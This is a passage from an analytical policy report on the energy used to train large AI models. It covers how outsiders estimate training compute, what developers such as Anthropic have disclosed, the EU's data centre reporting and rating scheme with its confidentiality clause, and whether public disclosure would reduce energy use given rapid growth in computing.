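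Exploratory runs are a large part of the difference. Developers test many designs on a small scale before committing to an expensive run. For a small family of Arabic models, *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026) gives 10.7 MWh for research and development and 41.6 MWh for the main training, so including research and development raises the total by 26%. The share at a commercial developer could be very different. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public track how developers allocate their computing power, which would help show how much goes into work other than the final runs.

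Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the scores it receives, complicates both the formula and the boundary. Generating the attempts often leaves chips idle. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, found that utilisation during post-training stayed well below 10%. Post-training took 4,000 of about 253,000 chip-hours. At the project's average speed, the same computation would have taken about 1,600, so an estimate that applies a single utilisation figure to all stages would miss more than half of the post-training hours.

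That matters little when post-training is under 2% of the total, but its share has been growing. Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies* estimated that computation for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. At that rate, it could soon make up most of the total.

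Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to particular tasks, raises a similar question. Ebert and colleagues cite a model that took 51,686 kWh to train and another 7,571 kWh, or about 15% more, to fine-tune.

The energy used to generate synthetic data is harder to assign. A developer may use an older model to write millions of practice problems for a new one. The electricity goes into running the older model, but the developer wouldn't have used that electricity if it weren't training the new one. If the problems later help to train three more models, someone has to decide whether to divide the energy among all four or assign it all to the first.

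Cloud companies also keep some chips and servers idle in case others fail or demand rises. Garland and Heneghan allow 10% for this spare capacity. Applying this and their 10% allowance for the network to training would raise the worked case from 54 to about 66 GWh. However, both allowances are assumptions about serving users, and a long training run uses its chips more steadily.

The widest boundary includes making the hardware. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which estimates the footprint of AI video generation, counts development work, idle power and a share of chip manufacture as part of training. Newkirk and colleagues cite a study of Google's AI chips in which operation caused 90% of lifetime emissions, or 70% after counting purchases of carbon-free electricity. Manufacture may therefore matter more in calculating carbon emissions than in calculating energy use.

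### What the largest developers have published

The most detailed energy figures come from research projects that release their models openly. Commercial developers publish far less, and Dalerci and colleagues found no energy figures for most of the models they reviewed. Meta is a partial exception. According to Newkirk and colleagues, it has estimated the carbon footprint of training its Llama models from chip-hours and the chips' rated power.

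Other large companies have instead published figures for the energy used to answer queries. Garland and Heneghan list 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, 0.24 for a median text prompt to Google's Gemini and 0.31 for a median query in a Microsoft study. At OpenAI's figure, the 54 GWh in the worked case would power about 160 billion queries. The average isn't comparable with the medians, because a few long requests can use most of the energy and raise the average well above the median. Training energy can't be worked out from any of these figures.

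Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Public estimates of the company's training compute, Kaplan added, have typically been too high. Many of the models took much less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. The 10^26 limit includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish.

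Under the other assumptions of the worked case, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 108 GWh, so most of these runs would have used less. Newer chips could lower the figure, and low utilisation during reinforcement learning could raise it.

Anthropic had earlier told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to the writer's correction, quoted in Willison (2025). The training cost gives another rough estimate of energy use. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would buy 15 million chip-hours, which would use about 23 GWh on the worked case's assumptions.

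The limit on a single run doesn't apply to the developer as a whole. According to 机器之心, Kaplan believes that a developer could stay among the leaders without any run above 10^26 FLOP, but still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. A developer's total energy use could therefore rise even if the energy used by each run stays level.

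### How outsiders estimate training compute

Without a figure from the developer, outsiders have to estimate the compute before they can estimate the energy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models, uses two main methods. One works from the number and type of chips and how long they ran. The other, which it prefers when it has enough information, counts operations from the model's design and its training data. A common approximation is

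training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, within 7% of the published figure. The method works well when developers publish parameter and token counts, but most leading developers publish neither.

Estimates for closed models are much less certain. Ritchie (2026) writes in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch AI's indirect estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that a chart by the research site Our World in Data has no figure for half of its models because nobody could make an estimate. Almost all of the leading models of the past year lack even a rough estimate. If the true energy of a run were 54 GWh, an error of that size in the compute could produce an energy estimate of 2 GWh or 1,600 GWh. The assumptions about utilisation, power and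 cooling changed the worked case by a factor of less than five. Outsiders would therefore learn more from an exact compute figure than from better data on servers and cooling.

One outside estimate shows how such errors arise. In a reply to backslashN, the forum member Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first models in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series. After the company's statement, he suggested that the model might be smaller, with less training data for its size, and the chips less heavily used than he had assumed. He also suspected that Anthropic had used 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers.

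The number format matters for energy because chips usually perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Nesov's revised assumptions imply about a quarter of the original FLOP, but he only halved his estimate of the hardware needed, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. If those chips ran for the same time, the energy estimate would also fall by about half. A correction to the compute estimate therefore changes the energy estimate proportionally only if the number format stays the same.

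### Working back from energy to compute

Anyone who has the energy figure can run the formula in reverse:

training compute = energy ÷ (power per chip × PUE) × peak chip speed × utilisation

Suppose a developer publishes the 54 GWh figure and a competitor knows the developer's chips and data centre PUE. If the competitor guesses that utilisation was between 30% and 50%, it can estimate the compute at between 3.75 × 10^25 and 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP, which is far more precise than most outside estimates. The calculation is less reliable if the figure also includes energy used for failed runs or generating synthetic data.

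Under the EU's Code of Practice, national regulators receive only the order of magnitude of the training compute but a more exact energy figure. A regulator that knew the type of chip could use the energy figure to recover much of the detail about compute that the Code removes, which weakens one of the Code's protections.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that developers keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing even the upper limit would hurt Anthropic somewhat, but considered the information too important to withhold. Competitors can use the compute figure to roughly estimate a developer's costs. At $2 per chip-hour, for example, the run in the worked case would cost about $69 million.

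It also helps competitors judge the developer's methods. They can test a released model to see how capable it is. If they also know that it took a third of the compute they would have needed, they know that a better training method exists and is worth looking for. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so Anthropic may have more to lose from such a comparison.

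METR, which evaluates AI models, had to leave most of the evidence it found most informative out of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions didn't specifically concern energy or compute, but a developer could give the same reason for withholding information about either.

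The case for secrecy is weaker for less detailed figures. A range such as 50 to 100 GWh, or an annual total for all training, would reveal little about the efficiency of any one model. Ebert and colleagues argue that publishing only aggregate data could protect trade secrets and still allow public scrutiny. However, if a developer trains only one large model a year, its annual total would reveal almost as much as a figure for that model.

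Outsiders could also check a figure without publishing it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that companies that rent out chips could verify how much computation a customer used without disclosing proprietary details. These companies already know how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and they could add meter readings. If a developer owns its data centres, an outside auditor would have to check the figure.

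## What the EU's data centre reporting scheme has produced

Since 2024, operators of large data centres in the EU have had to report how much energy each site uses. Developers train AI models in buildings like these, so the scheme is the nearest thing to a trial of compulsory energy reporting in their industry. About a third of the EU's estimated data centres reported in the first round. The public can see only averages and totals, because EU law makes each site's figures confidential.

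### What operators have to report

The Energy Efficiency Directive of September 2023 requires reporting from data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing power (4,380 MWh a year if drawn all year), except those that serve only defence or civil protection. A cluster of 20,000 chips at 1.3 kW each would draw 26,000 kW, so any EU site that can host a large training run is far above the threshold. The scheme doesn't cover sites outside the EU, where the largest American developers do much of their training.

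The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators to report each site's name, owner, location and type, along with 24 indicators that include total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, water use, reused heat, renewable energy, server capacity and data traffic. None of the indicators records what the computers were used for, so a site that trains AI models reports the same indicators as one that streams films.

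The scheme's measurement rules are much more exact than those in the AI Act, which allows estimates and doesn't define what to count. Data centre operators must measure total energy where the supply enters the site, and computing energy at the uninterruptible power supply, the battery-backed system that feeds the servers. They must also keep a record of their meters and measuring points for at least ten years.

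Data centre operators had to report their 2023 figures by 15 September 2024, and they must report each later year's figures by the following 15 May. They send the figures to a European database, through a national authority if their country has its own reporting scheme. The Commission can see the figures for every site, and each government can see those for sites on its territory.

### How many sites reported

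The consultancy EY and two research institutes analysed the first round of reporting for the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025). By June 2025, nine months after the deadline, they had figures from 770 data centres, or 35% of an estimated 2,199. They had no usable data from Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia or Slovenia.

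Germany had the highest reporting rate, at 73% (335 of an estimated 456 sites). The rate was 50% in France, 44% in the Netherlands, 15% in Ireland and 7% in Sweden. German sites made up 44% of all reporting sites, so the EU figures are skewed towards Germany.

The 35% isn't a compliance rate, because some of the sites in both numbers had no duty to report. Only 608 of the 770 were known to exceed 500 kW. Germany sets its own threshold at 300 kW, and some smaller sites elsewhere reported voluntarily. Nobody knows how many of the 2,199 exceed the threshold either. If all of them do, the rate is

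608 ÷ 2,199 ≈ 28%

If a third of them are too small, it is

608 ÷ 1,466 ≈ 41%

The true rate could also be lower than either figure. The estimate of 2,199 comes largely from Data Center Map, a website where operators voluntarily list their sites, mostly to attract customers. A bank that runs a data centre for its own use has little reason to list it there. If the list misses 500 large sites that didn't report, the rate falls to about 23%.

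### Why so many figures were missing

The consultants emphasise that many operators don't control the data. In a colocation data centre, the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and customers install their own servers. Colocation sites made up 54% of the data centres that reported. Their operators may not know what the servers can do, and their contracts may forbid them from passing on customers' information.

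This explains missing server data better than missing energy data. The regulation requires computing energy to be measured at the power supply, which the operator runs, so the operator should be able to read the meter without asking its tenants. Few of the sites that reported left out their energy use, although the regulation let them omit it in the first round for technical reasons. About 97% gave their total energy use and 96% gave a separate figure for computing equipment. Most of the missing energy data is therefore for sites that didn't report at all.

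Governments were partly responsible for that. No country could supply a complete list of its data centres, so authorities couldn't chase the operators they didn't know about. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Some operators also had technical trouble with the database, especially when uploading figures for many sites at once. At a workshop, 75% of the 71 people who answered a question about the scheme found it difficult or fairly difficult to use.

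Some of these problems should lessen as operators and governments gain experience, but experience alone did little to improve the quality of early reports under the NFRD.

### How reliable the figures were

The consultants judged 76.8% of the participating sites reliable, but their conclusion gives the share as about 80%. The higher figure matches their count of 151 sites with potentially unreliable values out of 770. The two percentages probably differ because the consultants used different totals.

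They tested for values outside a plausible range. One test divides a site's annual energy use by its installed power to get the hours it would have needed to run at full power. A site that reports 1,000 kW of installed power and 20 million kWh of energy use would have needed 20,000 hours, but a year has only 8,760. This test flagged 183 sites, more than any other test.

A few wrong entries can distort the averages badly. The average site reported 17,075 kW of installed power, while the median was 1,287 kW. Comparing these with the average and median energy use gives

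average: 19,805,775 kWh ÷ 17,075 kW ≈ 1,160 hours

median: 7,980,567 kWh ÷ 1,287 kW ≈ 6,200 hours

The first result suggests that some operators entered their power in the wrong unit, as the consultants also suspect. The second is plausible for equipment that runs day and night.

Range tests catch only values that look wrong. An operator that reports a PUE of 1.3 when the true figure is 1.5 would pass. No outside auditor has to check the meters, whereas the CSRD requires limited assurance. The database had no automatic checks in the first round, but the Commission plans to add warnings that appear as soon as an operator enters an unlikely figure.

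### What the figures show

Larger sites used less energy on cooling and other overheads. The table gives averages by site size, weighted by energy use. Some sites didn't state their size, and only 458 gave enough information to calculate water use.

| Installed power | Sites that reported | Average PUE | Water, litres per kWh of computing energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 kW | 101 | 1.63 | 0.19 |
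| 500–1,000 kW | 140 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| 1–2 MW | 185 | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 | 1.47 | 0.50 |
| Above 10 MW | 55 | 1.21 | 0.70 |

The European Commission's consultants think large sites do better because they are often newer and more professionally managed, and because efficient equipment pays off more at scale. The largest sites also used the most water per unit of computing, which fits the known trade-off that evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses up water.

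The EU-wide average PUE was 1.36, although most sites were less efficient than that. Suppose one site uses 100 GWh a year at a PUE of 1.2 and nine sites use 5 GWh each at 1.7. The average weighted by energy is

(100 × 1.2 + 45 × 1.7) ÷ 145 ≈ 1.36

The simple average of the same ten sites is 1.65. The weighted figure is better for judging the sector's energy use, and the simple one for judging how a typical operator performs.

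Operators reported that renewable sources supplied about 86% of their energy. About 70% of that was covered by guarantees of origin, certificates that a company can buy separately from the electricity. Only 0.2% was generated on site. An operator can therefore report 100% renewable energy for a data centre that draws the same electricity from the same grid as its neighbours. Operators reused only about 1.9% of their energy as heat, for example to warm nearby buildings.

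### How each site's figures became confidential

The directive requires operators to publish information about their data centres, except for trade secrets and other confidential information. It also states that the European database should be public only in aggregate. Neither rule specifies how a government should handle a request from a resident or journalist for one site's figures.

Article 5 of the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep all information and indicators for individual data centres confidential. It also classes this information as affecting operators' commercial interests, which is a ground for refusing requests under EU laws on access to documents and environmental information.

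*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), an investigation by two journalists, traced the confidentiality clause to industry lobbying. In its draft of December 2023, the Commission said only that the data should be "published in aggregated form". In early 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same wording for a new article on confidentiality. The Commission added it almost word for word to the text it published that March.

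The Commission told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An unnamed EU official said the Commission had received many comments about confidentiality and adopted a text that reflected them. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency and was taking further steps towards it "while protecting confidential business information". DigitalEurope didn't reply.

The Commission is right that it never planned to publish each site's figures, but the industry's amendment closed the route by which an outsider could have requested them. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they had to keep the figures confidential.

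Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main objection concerns the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. A site's server capacity might be useful to a competitor, for example, while its water use probably matters more to the town that shares the supply. The clause treats both as commercially sensitive, with no case-by-case assessment.

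In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to delete the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission was then revising the regulation and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

Sources close to the Commission told the journalists that it fears operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. That is possible, since authorities would struggle to punish operators they can't identify. But participation hasn't been high even with confidentiality. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program also publishes its figures site by site.

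Confidentiality also limits the kind of benchmarking that Tomar found among US plants. A data centre operator can compare its PUE with the average for sites of the same size or in the same country, but can't find out which competitor has the best PUE or how that competitor achieved it.

### The rating scheme

A new label will partly end this secrecy. On 21 September 2026 the Commission adopted a rating scheme for individual data centres above 500 kW. Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). That period ended in late November unless either extended it. If the scheme takes effect as planned, the first labels will appear in 2027.

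Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft, which set a deadline of 15 August 2027 for the first labels. The database would generate a public label for each site every year, with one grade from A to G for PUE and another for water use. The label would also show information such as where the site's energy comes from and whether it is ready to supply waste heat.

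An A rating requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and a G rating means a PUE above 1.90. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a March draft, sets the upper limit at 1.25 for a B and 1.35 for a C. On that scale, the EU average of 1.36 would narrowly miss a C, and the average for sites above 10 MW would fall within B.

PUE is an energy intensity measure, so a good grade doesn't mean low energy use. A site whose computing uses 100 GWh at a PUE of 1.15 uses 115 GWh in total and gets an A, while one whose computing uses 20 GWh at a PUE of 1.95 uses 39 GWh and gets a G.

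The grade can even get worse when a site saves energy. Say that a site's computers use 100 GWh and its cooling and other overheads use 25 GWh. The operator then installs servers that do the same work with 80 GWh, and the overheads stay the same:

before: (100 + 25) ÷ 100 = 1.25

after: (80 + 25) ÷ 80 ≈ 1.31

If more efficient servers cut a data centre's total energy use by 16% while cooling energy stays the same, its grade drops from B to C. In practice, more efficient servers would also need less cooling, which would reduce or remove the drop. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised the spring draft for leaving out the efficiency of the computing equipment. A developer that trained the same model with half the computation would get no credit for it on the label.

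Technology companies object to other features. CCIA Europe, one of their trade associations, complains that the scheme grades data centres on the same scale in Finland and southern Spain (Peters, 2026, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). An accompanying document will put a site's PUE in the context of local weather, but it won't change the site's grade. CCIA Europe also argues that the water grade could push operators towards cooling that uses more electricity, and that the scheme could drive investment out of the EU.

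The first-round figures partly support the point about climate. Finnish sites had an average PUE of 1.17 and Spanish ones 1.66. But Polish sites averaged 1.55, which hot weather can hardly explain, so the size and age of the buildings evidently matter too. A uniform scale is also useful to readers interested in total energy use, because electricity used for cooling in Spain still adds to the total. The complaint about water is weaker, because the label shows both grades and readers can see when an operator has improved one by worsening the other.

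### Binding limits in Germany and the EU's plans

A G rating on the label carries no penalty, and neither the reporting duty nor the rating scheme requires operators to save energy. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 does set efficiency limits. Data centres that open from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 within two years, while older sites must reach 1.5 by July 2027 and 1.3 by July 2030. The European Commission's consultants give the limit for new sites as 1.3, but they cite a draft of the law, not the Act as passed.

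A site with a PUE of 1.64, the average for EU sites between 500 and 1,000 kW, uses 16.4 GWh a year if its computers use 10 GWh. If the computers' energy use stayed the same, these limits would require the site to cut its total to 15 GWh by 2027 and 13 GWh by 2030, a reduction of about 21% overall.

New German sites must also reuse at least 10% of their energy as heat if they open from July 2026, rising to 15% for those that open from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. Operators have less control over this than over their PUE, because someone nearby has to want the heat, including in summer.

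Like the EU label, the German PUE limits don't cap total electricity use, so an operator can comply and still double its use by doubling its computing. But a regulator with accurate figures can enforce the limits without pressure from investors, journalists or residents, which makes reporting useful even if the public never sees the figures.

The EU may also set minimum performance standards for data centres. According to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a public consultation on the standards runs until 14 December 2026, and the Commission plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027. A supporting study began in early 2026 and will take 24 months, so the Commission plans to propose the law before the study ends.

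DigitalEurope (2026) has called performance standards premature and potentially harmful, and wants the EU to proceed in phases as evidence accumulates. The gaps in the first-round data partly support this argument, since a limit based on the 35% of sites that reported might be too strict or too lenient for the rest. However, operators could use the same argument for as long as they fail to report, so it is also a reason to enforce the reporting duty.

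### Whether operators have changed what they do

The Commission's first assessment covers only 2023 and has no earlier figures for comparison, so it doesn't show whether reporting changed operators' conduct. Operators have since had to report on 2024 and 2025, but simply comparing the yearly averages could be misleading.

New sites can lower the average even if no existing site improves. In the earlier example of ten sites, the weighted average PUE was 1.36. If a second large site opens that also uses 100 GWh at a PUE of 1.2, the average becomes

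(200 × 1.2 + 45 × 1.7) ÷ 245 ≈ 1.29

The sector would look more efficient, even though no operator had changed anything at an existing site and total energy use had risen by 69%. The average would also shift if more operators in Ireland or Sweden started reporting.

The definition of PUE may also change. Under the July 2026 draft, operators would measure computing energy at each rack instead of further back in the power supply. Suppose a site uses 125 GWh in total, of which 100 GWh leaves its uninterruptible power supply and 97 GWh reaches the racks. Its PUE would rise from 1.25 (125 ÷ 100) to 1.29 (125 ÷ 97). Linklaters expects the change to improve PUE values, but this calculation suggests it would worsen them. Either way, values from before and after the change would not be comparable.

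A difference-in-differences study of the same sites would be better, but similar sites that don't have to report are hard to find. The database contains few sites below the threshold, and some of those reported voluntarily. According to the consultants, signatories of the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact, an industry agreement with its own PUE targets, also represent about 90% of Europe's data centre capacity. Some improvement would therefore probably have happened without the law.

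Comparing Germany with France is more promising. Older German sites have to reach a PUE of 1.5 by July 2027, while similar French sites have to report but face no such limit. If both groups had previously been improving at the same rate, faster improvement in Germany would suggest how much a binding limit adds to the effect of reporting, but not what reporting achieves on its own.

Independent researchers have no access to individual sites' figures in the database. Even the Commission's consultants had to sign a confidentiality declaration, and they received anonymised data that identified each site's country but not its exact location. Public labels would let outsiders track a named site's PUE from 2027, by which time most sites will have been reporting for three years. The labels wouldn't show whether the site's total electricity use had risen or fallen.

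## Which findings carry over to large training runs

Most of the disclosure rules that changed companies' conduct gave comparable figures to people who could use them, but under the AI Act only developers and regulators see the energy records. The closest precedent is the two years in which American industrial sites reported their emissions only to the EPA. Tomar found no significant cut in emissions over that period. Developers might respond if they had to publish their figures, but their demand for computing power is growing so fast that a cut of the size seen in the carbon studies would offset only a few weeks' growth.

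### Public and comparable figures

Firms sometimes change their conduct when a rule makes existing figures more prominent, as happened with US mine safety records and UK carbon emissions. This finding does not carry over to large training runs, because there is no public record of their energy use to make more prominent.

Developers publish some related figures. Anthropic had to describe its costs before selling shares to the public. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a voluntary estimate covering one week, which put safety work at 6% and AI-driven research at a further 12%. These figures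 help investors and people interested in safety, but safety work's share can stay at 6% while the electricity it uses doubles.

Publishing energy figures would achieve little unless developers used common definitions. The Apertus developers could have defended energy totals that differed about ninefold, depending on how much of the project they counted. If developers could choose what to count each time, readers could not detect a real saving of 8%.

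Comparing runs of different sizes also requires a unit of output. A cement works can divide its emissions by tonnes of cement, but a training run produces one model, and models differ in quality. Dividing by the number of operations doesn't solve this. The worked case in the section on calculating energy used 54 GWh for 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a better method produced an equally good model with half the operations, the ratio wouldn't change:

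before: 54 GWh ÷ 50 = 1.08 GWh per 10^24 FLOP

after: 27 GWh ÷ 25 = 1.08 GWh per 10^24 FLOP

### What managers could learn

A manufacturer that has never added up its electricity use may find waste when it does, but leading AI developers have less to discover because they already monitor their chips closely. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that chips and staff were the largest expenses in training models such as GPT-4. At an assumed 8 cents per kWh, electricity for the worked case would cost about $4.3 million, compared with $69 million to rent the chips. Saving 8% of the energy would be worth about $350,000, or 0.5% of the rental cost.

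The price of electricity can understate its importance to AI companies, which have struggled to get grid connections for new data centres (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A developer with a fixed 100 MW connection has a strong reason to use less power per chip, with or without a reporting rule. But if it cuts power per chip by 8%, it can run about 9% more chips (1 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 1.09) and still use all 100 MW.

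Managers could learn more from competitors' figures than from their own, but outsiders' estimates are currently too rough for that. For example, Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind had computing power equivalent to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s at the end of 2025.

One AI developer's openness can encourage another's. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan published Anthropic's trend the next month, explicitly in response. Neither publication tested whether anyone trained differently afterwards, so this example doesn't show that disclosure changes how developers train models.

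The figures most useful for benchmarking are the ones developers most want to keep secret. And a developer that copied a more efficient method might use the savings to train a larger model. The cement plants in Tomar's study had less scope to expand output, because demand for cement is limited.

### Who could act on the figures

Investors have little reason to sell a developer's shares over an energy bill that is small compared with the cost of chips. People who live near data centres have more at stake. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) reports that data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity but are concentrated in a few places. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near the Memphis data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, after the company installed gas turbines.

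That resembles the fracking cases, in which residents could link a local harm to a named operator. But people in Memphis would need figures for the site's turbines and electricity use, because they could learn little about the local air from the energy used to train Grok 4.

Users could put pressure on developers by choosing efficient models, and an experiment has tested whether they would. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 British workers to choose between two fictional language models. One had five stars for performance and the other three. A randomly chosen 173 of the workers also saw energy grades in the style of the EU's appliance label, F for the five-star model and B for the three-star one. The other 192 saw only the stars.

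Without the energy grades, 4.7% chose the efficient model. With them, 39.3% did. The odds of choosing it, meaning the number who did divided by the number who didn't, were

without grades: 9 ÷ 183 ≈ 0.05

with grades: 68 ÷ 105 ≈ 0.65

The odds were therefore about 13 times as high. After adjusting for participants' environmental attitudes, Klesel and Messer estimated an odds ratio of 12.89, with a margin of error from about 6 to 27. The grades had a stronger effect on people with greener attitudes.

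Participants were not told that both options used the same model, GPT-4o mini. Those who chose the "efficient" option were still less satisfied (median score 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expected a worse model thought they had got one. This explanation is plausible, but participants chose their own option, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

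People who chose the efficient model didn't write significantly more or longer prompts, so there was no sign that a green choice made them feel free to use more. The experiment was too small to rule out such an effect.

Because the researchers assigned the grades at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than most studies of company reporting. But participants earned £1 for about ten minutes' work, and little depended on getting a good answer. An office worker with a deadline might ignore the grade. Effects outside the laboratory can be much smaller. Klesel and Messer cite research in which showing households how their energy use compared with their neighbours' typically reduced it by 2%.

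The experiment also concerns the energy efficiency of models people are about to use, rather than the energy already used to train them. It supports putting a label on the screen where people choose a model, but it is weak evidence that the AI Act's records, which users never see, would change behaviour. A developer might resist such a label if customers took a good energy grade as a sign of poor quality.

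### Lessons from rules on training data

Governments have already tried disclosure rules for another part of AI development, training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three fallacies in these rules. It analyses how the rules are designed but doesn't measure whether any of them changed developers' conduct.

One problem has been called the specification gap, in which a rule asks for information that doesn't serve its purpose. California's law AB 2013 requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, partly to protect privacy. But someone who wants to know whether a developer used their personal data would need a way to search the dataset. A rule on training energy would have the same problem if legislators wanted it to help residents, who need figures for each site, or users, who need figures for each task.

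The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet it later stopped random checks. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and civil penalties are limited to $2,500 per violation.

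Energy rules should do better on enforcement and verification. The AI Act has a designated enforcer and large fines, and electricity use leaves records outside the developer's control. A utility or cloud company can confirm a meter reading, but usually no outsider has a copy of the training data.

Relevant and accurate figures do not by themselves close the impact gap. Readers must also understand them and have alternatives, and companies must respond as legislators intended. Shen and colleagues note that almost every developer trains on as much of the internet as possible, so customers who object to this have no alternative. Customers who care about energy have more choice, since many developers offer smaller models.

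Companies can also comply in unhelpful ways. After US law began to require sesame on allergen labels, more products listed it, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could report a high estimate of its energy use in the first year, which would make later figures look like savings. Requiring meters from the start would largely prevent this.

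### An 8% cut and a yearly doubling

Suppose that a public reporting rule did work, and that training runs used 8% less energy than they otherwise would. That is an assumed figure, similar to the cuts in some carbon studies. If training energy grows by a constant factor each year, the time it takes growth to cancel the cut is

weeks = 52 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − 0.08)) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If energy use doubles every year, this gives

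52 × 0.0834 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 6.3 weeks

Epoch AI estimates that the power needed to train frontier models has grown by 2.1 times a year since 2010, with a margin of error from 1.9 to 2.2. At that rate, growth would cancel the cut in about 5.8 weeks. But training runs have also become longer, by a factor of four over ten years according to Epoch AI, or about 15% a year. Since energy is power multiplied by time, energy per run would have grown by about 2.4 times a year (2.1 × 1.15), which would cancel the cut in about five weeks.

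That trend may not have continued. The data end in September 2025, and Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less computation than outsiders thought. If energy per run now grew by only 30% a year, that growth would cancel the cut in about 17 weeks.

Slower growth in single runs wouldn't necessarily mean slower growth in total energy use. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. According to Ostrovsky, final training runs take less than a quarter of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the share were 25%, an 8% cut in the final run's energy use would reduce energy use for all research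 and development by only 2%.

Energy intensity can improve quickly while the total rises. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single AI data centre doubles every 10 months, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* that the record for computing capacity doubles every 7 months. These rates give

power: 2^(12 ÷ 10) ≈ 2.3 times a year

computing: 2^(12 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.3 times a year

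power per unit of computing: 2.3 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 0.70

The largest site therefore needs about 30% less power per unit of computing each year, while its total power more than doubles. A developer could truthfully advertise the 30% reduction in every annual report. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the same pattern in costs as a Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource as it gets cheaper that total spending rises.

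An 8% cut would still be useful. If it lasted, energy use would stay 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the saving would grow as the total grew. Epoch AI has forecast that the largest runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. Saving 8% of 4 gigawatts would free 320 megawatts, about three times the power of the largest runs when Epoch AI made the forecast. But total energy use would fall only if developers limited how much they train, and no carbon disclosure study suggests they would.

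### Ways around a rule on training runs

Carbon cuts in the US were largest in industries that couldn't easily move. Training is easier to move than cement-making, because developers can send the finished model anywhere over the internet. Whether a developer can avoid reporting by moving depends on what triggers the duty to report.

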